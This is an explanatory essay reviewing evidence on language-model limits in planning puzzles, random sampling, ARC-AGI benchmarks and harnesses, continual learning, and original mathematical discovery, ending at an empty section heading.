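Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues called their 2022 paper *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*. Their best-known test is Blocksworld, in which the model must rearrange piles of blocks by moving one block at a time. In a disguised version, they replaced the usual words with unrelated ones: picking up a block became "attack" and stacking it became "overcome". The rules stayed the same, and a conventional planning program solves both versions equally well. In their 2023 tests, GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary problems and almost none of the disguised ones. Its success on the ordinary version must therefore have depended heavily on familiar words.

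In September 2024, the same group tested the reasoning model o1-preview. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones, which earlier models had almost always failed. Training a model to reason at length had therefore overcome much of the failure, and the claim in the title was too broad. Wording and length still mattered, though. The model solved only about 24% of ordinary problems that needed at least 20 moves, and the next dispute was mostly about length.

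### The Illusion of Thinking

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple claimed in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that reasoning models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities" for planning tasks. They tested the models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31, 8 need 255 and 10 need 1,023. The models had to list every move, and a program checked the list. Each model got 25 attempts per size and up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

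Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks and almost never succeeded with eight. The other reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, also did well on smaller puzzles and then failed on larger ones. As the puzzles approached the size at which they failed, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues gave ordinary models enough drafts to use as many tokens as the reasoning models, and both kinds still failed on the largest puzzles. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help either.

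Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, called the paper "pretty devastating to LLMs". He granted that many people also fail with eight disks, but argued that we build computers to be more reliable than people. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the paper's lead authors, told him that the argument rested on how the models went wrong, above all their failure to follow an algorithm they had been given, and not on a comparison with people.

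Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, objected that the test had produced the failures. One objection was that models sometimes stopped early, writing that the pattern continued and that they wanted to avoid making the answer too long, and the marking counted this as a failure to reason. Lawsen estimates ten tokens per move, so a 12-disk solution takes about 41,000 tokens and fits within the limit, while a 13-disk solution doesn't. But eight disks need only about 2,600 tokens, so the limit can't explain a collapse there. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that the models misjudge how much room they have and stop too soon.

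In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues answered that the models went wrong well before their answers got long. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40, and an illegal move can't be explained as a decision to abbreviate. They also removed towers of more than 12 disks and repeated the test on R1 with random sampling switched off, in case unlucky tokens were to blame. R1 still collapsed at eight disks, where it had scored 18% with sampling on.

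A constant risk of error per move doesn't explain the results either. A model that usually fails by about move 40 would finish a five-disk tower less than two-thirds of the time, yet Claude was nearly perfect at that size. It also got past move 100 with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. Something about the larger towers made it fail earlier, even though no single move is harder. Copying the design of *LEAD* (2026), which has the model write the resulting position with each move, could show why, because it separates choosing a wrong move from losing track of the disks.

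Lawsen's objection to the river-crossing puzzle was much more damaging. In this puzzle, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Apple's test included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three people. These have no solution, so the models scored zero on them. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those sizes, but they point out that the models mostly failed from three pairs onward, and the shortest solution for three pairs takes only 11 trips.

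Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. A full list would have 32,767 moves, but the programs took fewer than 5,000 tokens. They were nearly always correct, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the code is well known and probably in the training data, and compare the request to letting a student use software in an exam on integration by hand. Their claim is therefore about models without tools, and is weak evidence about what a model can do for someone who wants the puzzle solved.

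### Later replications

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To remove answer length as a factor, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the last one had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, with ten runs per size. Two copies of the model taking turns struggled from four disks, making mostly legal moves but going in loops. Output length was therefore at most part of the problem.

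The results for river crossing were very different. When tested only on solvable versions, the model reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which takes nearly 200 trips. The hardest versions were four and five pairs in a boat for three, so the number of moves was a poor guide to difficulty. With a boat for four, two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and these two trips repeat until everyone is across, without ever separating an actor from their agent. A boat for three allows no such simple routine, so the solver has to search.

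Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, then solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single mistake. Their software asked for one move at a time and showed the model only what it needed for that move. It drew repeated answers until one was k votes ahead of every other, and discarded badly formatted answers because these tend to contain other errors too. If a single answer is right with probability p and there is one competing wrong answer, the vote picks the right one with probability

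pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

Suppose p, the chance that a single move is correct, is 99%. Without a vote, a million correct moves in a row are practically impossible. If a move needs a lead of three votes to be accepted, the whole run succeeds about a third of the time, and with a lead of four, about 99% of the time. Relatively small models without long reasoning were enough. So drafts help with this puzzle if the harness compares them after every move, whereas almost all whole solutions contain an error. However, the researchers divided the task into steps themselves, so the result doesn't show that a model could have organised the work.

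*The Illusion of Thinking* tested models from early 2025. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles without tools, at increasing levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%. Success fell steeply on most puzzles, especially between the third and fourth levels, but the level at which it fell depended on the model. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi. GPT-5 Pro solved logic problems up to the sixth level, only DeepSeek V3.2 solved the hardest Rubik's Cube, and hardly any model solved even the easiest Sudoku.

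Utsho and colleagues expected a model that really follows an algorithm to get worse gradually, so they read the sudden drops as a sign of brittle shortcuts. But their own formula for a chain of moves predicts sudden drops even for a model that understands the algorithm perfectly and makes errors at a small, steady rate. If each move is right with probability 99.5%, the model completes five disks 86% of the time, seven disks 53%, eight disks 28% and nine disks 8%. Its success rate falls this quickly because every extra disk doubles the number of moves.

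The marking also counted any deviation from the required format as a failure. This may matter most for Kimi K2, which produced no complete, readable answer in nearly half of its attempts. The Sudoku prompt gave the grid as one string of 81 characters, which makes the columns hard to identify for a model that processes text as tokens. Giving the row and column of every digit would show whether this layout caused the failures.

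Without tools, models up to GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro become unreliable at exact puzzles beyond a size that depends on the model and the puzzle. This is a narrower limitation than a failure to reason. Apple's finding that including an algorithm in the prompt doesn't help is harder to explain away than the collapse in accuracy on larger puzzles, although both findings come from early 2025 models.

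### Choosing at random

Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, studied how language models pick at random, a task where no single answer is wrong. They claim that leading models' ability to sample directly from a stated distribution is "fundamentally flawed". Such a flaw matters when someone could exploit a predictable choice. In one test, a model guarded four servers and could inspect one at a time. The prompt told it to choose each with equal probability so that an attacker couldn't predict its choice.

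Over 1,024 separate requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C 70% of the time and server B 30%. It chose A or D only about three times. An attacker who noticed this and targeted D would succeed 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% against a guard who really chose at random.

Gu and colleagues found similar biases when they asked models to pick a digit, a colour or a number from a bell curve. They report p-values, the probability of results at least this uneven if the choices were really random. For digits from Gemini 3 Pro, the p-value was below 10⁻³⁰⁰. This shows that the bias is real but not how large it is, since even a slight bias gives a tiny p-value with enough samples. The server test gives a better indication of size.

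The models interpreted the request correctly. In one reasoning trace, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that each digit should have a one-in-ten chance, picked 7 and added that there was "no bias". Removing the written reasoning didn't fix the problem and sometimes made it worse. Asked to choose a number between 1 and 100 without reasoning, Qwen3-8B answered 42 every time. Raising the temperature made the choices more even, but they still failed the test, and at very high settings the models often couldn't put the number in the requested format.

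Much of the bias seems to come from later training. When the open model OLMo3-7B-Think had to name a digit immediately, it gave 3 a probability of 69%, while the base model gave each digit a probability between 6% and 14%. Training that rewards one good answer may well teach a model to favour a single choice, though the comparison doesn't show which part of the training caused the bias.

Showing a model all its previous choices made it spread its choices more evenly across the digits, but it then avoided digits it had recently chosen, as people do when they try to be random. When it had to write 1,024 digits in one go, the sequence sometimes repeated every ten digits.

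A random-number tool works only if someone sets it up properly. Gemini models with access to Python called the standard random-number function but usually didn't give it a seed, the starting value that determines which numbers come out. The software that ran the code apparently started from the same state each time, so the results repeated. When prompted to use the current time as the seed, Gemini 3 Pro did so reliably and its choices passed as random, but Gemini 2.5 models sometimes ignored the instruction.

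The models are good at using external randomness. One prompt supplied the number 0.639 and asked for one of seven colours. Qwen3-32B multiplied the number by seven, got 4.48, rounded down to 4 and took the colour at that position, counting from zero. Choices made this way passed the statistical tests. So the models can do the calculation and lack only a source of random numbers.

In principle, a model could also collect randomness from its own tokens. Suppose it writes "heads" 60% of the time, independently each time. Whether ten such words contain an even number of heads is almost a fair coin toss, because the bias nearly cancels out. Asking a model to invent a seed isn't enough, since Gu and colleagues found that models produce certain seeds more often than others. But Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, had models write a long arbitrary string first and calculate their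 choice from it, and report results close to those of a random-number generator. The claim therefore doesn't hold for every possible prompt, but it still holds for a plain request to pick at random, which a 2026 model will answer with some options more often than it should.

### Where the failures came from

The remedies that worked show what caused each failure. Models failed at multiplication mainly because they had to answer immediately, and the same models do far better when they can write out their working. The reversal curse came from training, since putting the fact in the prompt or training on reversed text removes it, but a better argument about the fact does not. Models failed the large river-crossing puzzles because those puzzles had no solution. Training also seems to have caused much of the bias in random choice, though the evidence is a comparison of only a few models.

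Models fail at the Tower of Hanoi for more than one reason. Some stopped early, but most of the failures Apple examined were wrong moves partway through a task that fitted easily within the output limit. Voting on every move removed these errors, so they were errors of reliability, and models still make them without voting.

None of the four claims holds for models with tools, because a calculator, a search engine, a short program or a properly seeded random-number generator gets round each failure. But either the model or its user has to identify the need for the tool. A model that treats its choice of 7 as unbiased has no reason to use a random-number generator, and the Gemini models that did use one mostly failed to seed it until the prompt told them to. To test for this weakness, an experimenter could give a model Python, ask it plainly for a random choice without hinting that its own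 would be biased, and count how often it calls a correctly seeded generator.

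## Learning something new: the ARC-AGI tests and learning after training

Every language model has read about multiplication and the Tower of Hanoi many times. François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks that skill at such familiar tasks reveals little about intelligence, because developers can buy almost any level of it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Leaving out some weights, his measure is the average over many tasks of

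difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience).

The top term is larger when the new situations differ more from those the learner has practised. Suppose two players start with the same knowledge and become equally good at chess, one after 50 games and the other after 5 million. By this measure, the player who needed 50 games is far more intelligent.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs the ARC-AGI tests to try to measure this. Its technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The tests are meant to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and that ability. The foundation writes a new version when models catch up with the old one, so no result could refute the claim that some gap remains. Results on a single version can refute a narrower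 claim, because that version fixes the tasks, the scoring and the comparison with people.

### Puzzles on a grid

Each task in ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes rules such as objects moving as if gravity pulled them, or everything disappearing except the largest structure. The tasks assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that an object stays the same object when it moves. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the format but requires several steps of reasoning. People need about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task and five minutes for an ARC-AGI-2 task.

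The foundation tested ARC-AGI-2 tasks on more than 400 untrained participants to establish that people could do them. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* explains that at least two people had to solve each task within two attempts. Each task is therefore solvable by some people, but the average person solves only about 60% of them.

Making language models larger raised their scores on ARC-AGI-1 only slightly. The best entry in a 2020 contest got about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best contest entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights using the examples in the puzzles it is about to solve. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 then did very well on ARC-AGI-1, but *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* reports that it got only about 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in April 2025. A little over a year later,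 Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

The foundation suspects that part of this progress came from training on huge numbers of similar puzzles. Models receive the puzzles as grids of digits, and when Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think worked on one, it wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. Those are the right colours, but the prompt didn't give the colour code or mention ARC-AGI, so the model had evidently seen a lot of ARC material. It still had to solve private puzzles it hadn't seen, but someone who has practised on a million similar puzzles needs to learn little that is new to solve another.

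The ARC-AGI-2 contest ended with the results of 4 December 2026. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, solved 91.25% of the private tasks with open-source AI and no internet access, according to the press release *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. Three other teams passed 85%. The winning score a year earlier was 24%.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched on 25 March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The game waits for each move.

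The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes one of the games, cd82, in which the player has to rotate a container, pour paint from it and match a target. A new player doesn't know that any of the shapes is a container. They have to press a key, see what moves, work out what pouring does, and guess that the picture elsewhere on the screen is the target. Eight of the eleven people who tried cd82 finished all six levels. The first level of every game is deliberately easy and serves as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

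The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If a typical successful person finishes a level in h actions and the AI takes a, the level scores

(h / a)²,

up to a maximum of 115%. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that needs five times as many gets 4%, at which point the official test cuts it off. Later levels count more, and a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. Thinking is free, because only moves in the game count as actions.

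At launch, every leading model scored below 1%. In the foundation's table from April, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 0.5%. The first level of a five-level game is worth one fifteenth of that game's score, so a model would score about 0.5% if it matched people on the first level of one game in thirteen and completed no other levels.

The claim that people can solve 100% of the games depends on how the games were chosen. The foundation tested nearly 500 members of the public in San Francisco, about ten on each game, and included only games that at least two of them finished. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games. All ten players finished the game r11l, but only 2 of 12 finished sp80. People finished the game in 145 of the 342 attempts, or 42%. The forum user momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, compared the headline claim to p-hacking,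 which means adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. The comparison seems fair for the human figure, which is close to a pass@10 for people. It doesn't explain the models' scores, though, because the models rarely get through the tutorial and would do badly against any human baseline.

### Forgetting after every move

By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% on the official test. The low score puzzled its developers because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the harness. After every move, the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning and kept only its past moves and short replies. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. Each picture of the grid has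 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record could hold only about 42 pictures.

A person in the same position would have to play with only a short list of their recent moves and no memory of why they made them. OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the model's private reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games, so the changes closed most of the gap.

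Some news reports compared the 38.3% with the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 scored on the official test. The two scores are not comparable, because the official test uses 55 hidden games that are considerably harder than the 25 public ones. NVIDIA (2026) made a similar comparison when it announced that its agent software had raised Opus 5 from 30% to 100%. Those two figures also come from different sets of games.

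The foundation has since tested models on the official games in both ways. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to write. Its other setup, which it calls a provider adapter, also uses the developer's own settings for keeping reasoning and for summarising. The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

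| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The fair comparison between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is an enormous improvement in a few months. Many reports of Astra's launch compared 99.9% with 7.8%, but Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that those scores come from different harnesses.

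With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra scored 98.6%. On 96% of levels, it used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level, and on average it used about half as many. Before the launch, the foundation had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI even after an AI could finish the games, but that prediction failed within six months. ARC Prize now thinks that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

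Results from another system fit that view. On the public games, the agent in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) cleared 143 of 183 levels, and its median action count on the cleared levels was 23% below the human baseline. It lost points mostly by failing to finish levels. The paper attributes this more to perception than to planning, because the model has to interpret a picture given as rows of numbers.

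### Revealing the capability or supplying it

Software can raise a score without the model learning anything. The foundation showed this by releasing a harness that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. Less extreme harnesses can contain hints about how such games usually work. Before the launch, the foundation had researchers build harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game tr87 but stayed at 0% on bp35. That game may be hard, since only 2 of 14 people finished it, but at least ten of them got through six levels, and a model that had learned to play new games should have completed at least one.

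For that reason, the official test originally allowed no special harness. The foundation held that a future AGI wouldn't need someone to prepare it for each new kind of task, just as a person taking the test doesn't. Chollet refined this position after OpenAI's report. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allows general settings that every customer can use and that weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3. Developers will then use different settings, which makes comparisons between companies less clean, but he accepts this if they report the settings and the cost.

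This seems to be the right place to draw the line. The adapter contains no information about any game, so the model still has to discover the rules and the goal. People also remember their thoughts from one move to the next, and nobody calls that outside help. So for the claim that a language model can't learn an unfamiliar game, adding the adapter is much more like removing an obstacle than installing a skill.

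There is also a reasonable case for the standard harness. It lets a model write down anything it may need later, so a model that scores 62.7% this way and 99.9% with the adapter evidently isn't very good at deciding what to write down. A company whose software can't use the adapter would run into this weakness. It is still a much smaller weakness than being unable to learn, and by December Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2% with the standard harness.

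With reasoning turned off, Astra scored 35.2% in the standard harness and 96.7% with the adapter. Most of that gain must have come from keeping or summarising the history of the game, since there was presumably little private reasoning to preserve. In the standard harness, Astra also did worse with a little reasoning (17.5%) than with none. This may be because a model with private reasoning does its useful thinking there, where the harness deletes it, whereas a model without private reasoning has to think in its reply, which the harness keeps. An experimenter could check this by switching on the adapter's two settings separately.

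High scores on ARC-AGI-3 may also partly reflect preparation for this kind of test. Opus 5 was the first Claude model that Anthropic developed after the format became public. Its gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was far smaller on Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 worked out the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined its rules in an unusual way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on similar games, though they can't show what data Anthropic used.

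Human players also had some preparation, though a few games of practice is very different from thousands. They tried about nine games in each 90-minute session, so by the last one they knew roughly what to expect.

Action counts don't measure computation. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per attempt before bonuses. Chollet's formula has no term for computation either, so a system can count as highly intelligent by his measure even if it is very expensive to run.

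The foundation doesn't regard Astra as AGI. Unlike most real work, the games in ARC-AGI-3 follow fixed rules and have a definite end. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027.

### What remains when the game is over

A model that finishes a game of ARC-AGI-3 has learned how the game works, but that knowledge is stored only in the text kept from one move to the next. Playing doesn't change the model's weights, so if the harness deletes the text, the model has to learn the game again from scratch. This is mainly what people mean when they say that language models don't keep learning after training.

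The claim is true of the weights of most models in use, but only because their developers freeze them. Anyone can keep training an open model. The more interesting question is whether a system built around a language model can do what people do by continuing to learn. People remember what happened last week, get better with practice, keep old skills while learning new ones, and need fairly little experience to learn. A system could do some of these things without the others, so each needs its own test.

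### Remembering across sessions

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) scored GPT-4 and GPT-5 out of ten on each of ten abilities from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence. GPT-5 got 57 points in total and GPT-4 got 27, but both got zero for storing new long-term memories. Both got four for retrieving what they had stored in training, earning those points for fluent recall and losing the other six because they hallucinated.

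The score of zero depends on what the test allows. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long contexts and searches through outside documents as workarounds that hide the missing ability. That is a reasonable way to describe the network, but an employer who wants an assistant to remember a client's preferences won't care whether they are stored in the weights or in a file.

*LongMemEval* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests the whole assistant with 500 questions about information scattered through long conversation histories. Some questions require facts from several sessions, and others require noticing that an old fact is no longer true. Commercial assistants and models with long contexts lost about 30% of their accuracy when they had to remember information across such histories. Those assistants are now old, so the figure is a poor guide to current ones.

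The test shows why notes don't automatically solve the problem. Suppose a user mentions a peanut allergy in January and asks for a biscuit recipe in March. The system must have written down the allergy when it seemed unimportant, and must look it up when the request doesn't mention allergies. Storing everything avoids having to decide what to write down, but the store fills up. A context of a million tokens holds about 750,000 English words. An assistant that reads and writes 20,000 words a day would fill it in just over five weeks.

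A harness can work around this by keeping the complete record outside the context. Alexis Fox and co-authors won first prize for papers in ARC Prize 2026 with a system that lets a model write code to search everything it has seen and done. Faisal says such software can change a score as much as the choice of model does. But the evidence comes from games that take hours at most, and a record of years of someone's work would be much harder to search.

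### Improving with practice

Notes can hold methods as well as facts. In *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, Suzgun and colleagues (2025) let models keep a file of useful strategies while they worked through a series of problems. One task was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4o solved about 10% of the puzzles without the file. With the file, it wrote a Python program that tries the combinations, saved the program for reuse, and solved 99%.

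The model improved from experience without any change to its weights, so the claim that models can't improve with practice is false in general. But most of the improvement came in one jump, when the model found a program that solves every problem of that kind. A violinist or a nurse improves over thousands of attempts at things they couldn't fully describe, and that sort of skill is hard to write down in a note.

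Changing the weights during use might work better. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes an agent from May 2026 that keeps updating its weights from level to level and game to game. It scored 63.1% on the public games, while GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 38.3% with OpenAI's settings. But the scores alone don't show how much the continued learning contributed, because the two systems differ in many ways and the designers of any system may have used the public games while building it.

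A controlled version would be fairly easy to run. An experimenter could give the same agent 50 new games in random order, once with its notes and weights carried over between games and once with both reset after every game. If practice helps, the agent should do increasingly better in the first run than in the second. People should play the same sequence, because they also learn what such games tend to be like. The official ARC-AGI-3 scores can't show whether practice helps, because they average over all the games and ignore the order.

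### Learning without losing old skills

When a network trains only on new material, it tends to lose what it learned earlier, because the training changes weights that the old skills also depend on. Psychologists and computer scientists have called this catastrophic forgetting since the 1980s. Storing new information in notes avoids the problem because it doesn't change the weights. A system that retrains a temporary copy of the model for one puzzle and then discards the copy also avoids it, but keeps nothing it learned from the puzzle.

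In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin and colleagues (2025) taught a model new facts and then tested it on general-knowledge questions that it could previously answer. Its score on these questions fell by 89% with ordinary retraining of all the weights, and by 71% with LoRA, a common method that trains only a small set of added weights. Their own method uses a network with a large table of memory slots and changes only the slots that the new facts use much more than other text does. With this method, the model learned the new facts just as well, and its general-knowledge score fell by only 11%.

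Later work also points to the training method as the cause. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Shenfeld and colleagues show a model a demonstration in the prompt, then train it to behave that way without the demonstration. Because the model learns from its own outputs, its behaviour changes less than when it copies someone else's answers. One model learned several skills in succession this way without getting worse at the earlier ones. This refutes the claim that a language model must forget old skills when it learns new ones, although learning a handful of skills is far short of learning continuously for years.

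Developers usually deal with the problem by retraining periodically on a mixture of old and new data, then checking that the old skills survived. This works for public knowledge. A model released in December can answer questions about events from that spring that its predecessor couldn't. Periodic retraining doesn't help an employee who corrects an assistant on Monday and wants it to do better on Tuesday, and the company may not want its corrections in a model that everyone uses. Using notes is still mostly the practical choice for those purposes.

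### Learning from as little data as a child

A child hears fewer than 100 million words by about age 12. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens, which is over 100,000 times as much text. The usual remedies don't reduce this difference, because notes and long contexts are used only after training, and periodic retraining adds more data.

How much this matters for Chollet's measure depends on whether pretraining counts as experience or as prior knowledge in his formula. If it counts as experience, the denominator is huge and language models are very inefficient learners. If it counts as prior knowledge, a fair comparison would also have to include whatever evolution has built into people, and nobody knows how to measure that as an amount of text. ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions in a new game, which avoids the issue. By that count Astra learns faster than the median adult,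 but only after training on far more text than anyone could read.

The BabyLM Challenge tests the question directly by limiting models to 100 million words of training text. The 2025 round also limited them to ten passes through the text. In the first round, in 2023, the winning models did better on the organisers' tests than some models trained on trillions of words. So a network can learn a surprising amount of English grammar from about as many words as a child encounters. But the tests cover much less than a twelve-year-old can do, and a model that does well on them may not be able to follow a lesson or explain a joke.

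Children also see, touch and ask questions, which may make each word more useful to them. BabyLM has a track for models that learn from both images and text, but in 2024 no entry beat the organisers' baseline models. Either pictures help less than people expect or researchers haven't found a good way to use them.

On a narrow task, a suitable design can replace a great deal of data. Cognizant trained a model with 75 million parameters from scratch, using only ARC puzzles and altered copies of them. Training and testing took about four hours on one graphics processor. The model solved about 76% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1, with two attempts per task. The designers had built in the two-dimensional layout of the grid, which an ordinary language model has to work out from a sequence of tokens. But the same approach solved only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2, and the model can only do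 grid puzzles. No one has yet trained a model that can pick up as wide a range of new skills as a child does after training on only as much language as a child receives.

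## Original ideas and research judgement

Discovering something that nobody knew is different from learning a game that is new to the player. People doubted that a machine could discover anything new even before electronic computers existed. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

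In 1950, Turing considered two readings of Ada Lovelace's objection. One is that machines never do anything really new. He thought people might fail the same test, because nobody can be sure that their original work didn't grow out of what their teachers taught them. The other is that machines never surprise us. He replied that they often surprised him, usually because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He thought the objection relied on the false assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it.

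Neither version makes a good test. A broken calculator can surprise its owner, and nobody has said how new "really new" has to be.

### A connection that nobody had made

A question from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel comes much closer to a test. He wondered why models that have memorised nearly all of human knowledge hadn't made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question*, 2025). He thought a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom, and see a cure. The economist Tyler Cowen had joked in 2023 that the models probably had made discoveries but nobody had asked them, though by February 2025 he was less sure.

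In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson made a discovery of this kind by comparing two sets of medical papers that didn't cite each other. One set described changes in the blood of people with Raynaud's syndrome, which cuts off circulation to the fingers, and the other described what fish oil does to blood. He proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later gave the idea some support. A model would pass Patel's test if it linked known facts that nobody had linked before and the link held up when someone checked it.

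The comparison with people is weaker than it sounds, because no person has memorised that much. People also miss connections between facts they know. Farmers bred animals selectively for thousands of years before Darwin and Wallace proposed that nature does something similar, and millions of people looked at maps of Africa and South America without thinking of continental drift.

### Open problems in mathematics

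At the end of 2025 there was still little to report about original ideas from language models. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 77% on olympiad-style science questions, each with one checkable answer, and 25% on research tasks that take a scientist at least three to five hours. But it also mentions that the physicist Steve Hsu had published a paper whose central idea came from GPT-5.

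OpenAI ran a much larger test in October 2026. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. On 6 October it posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of the problems, about 9%. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error.

One correct solution is enough to refute the claim that models can't discover anything new, even if they fail on the other 91%. But the failures matter to whoever pays for the attempts. After OpenAI's model Astra solved ten open problems in August, *Math used to be strangely hard for LLMs* called it a fantastic result for $2,000 but added that the price left out failed attempts. If one attempt in ten succeeds, each success costs ten times as much as an attempt, on average.

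On the same day as the manuscripts, OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Both hypotheses limit the error in a standard formula for the number of primes up to x. Ignoring smaller factors, the Riemann hypothesis limits the error to about √x, and the weaker form limits it to x^θ for some fixed θ below 1. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026) reports that the formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes among the first trillion whole numbers and is off by 38,262. The Riemann hypothesis implies an error below about 1.1 million there, and it implies similar limits for numbers too large to check by counting.

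The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating found many familiar ideas in the quasi-Riemann proof. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, he says that people had toyed with these ideas but perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put them together. Combining known ideas in this way is almost exactly what Patel had asked for, though in mathematics instead of medicine.

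### Who found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis?

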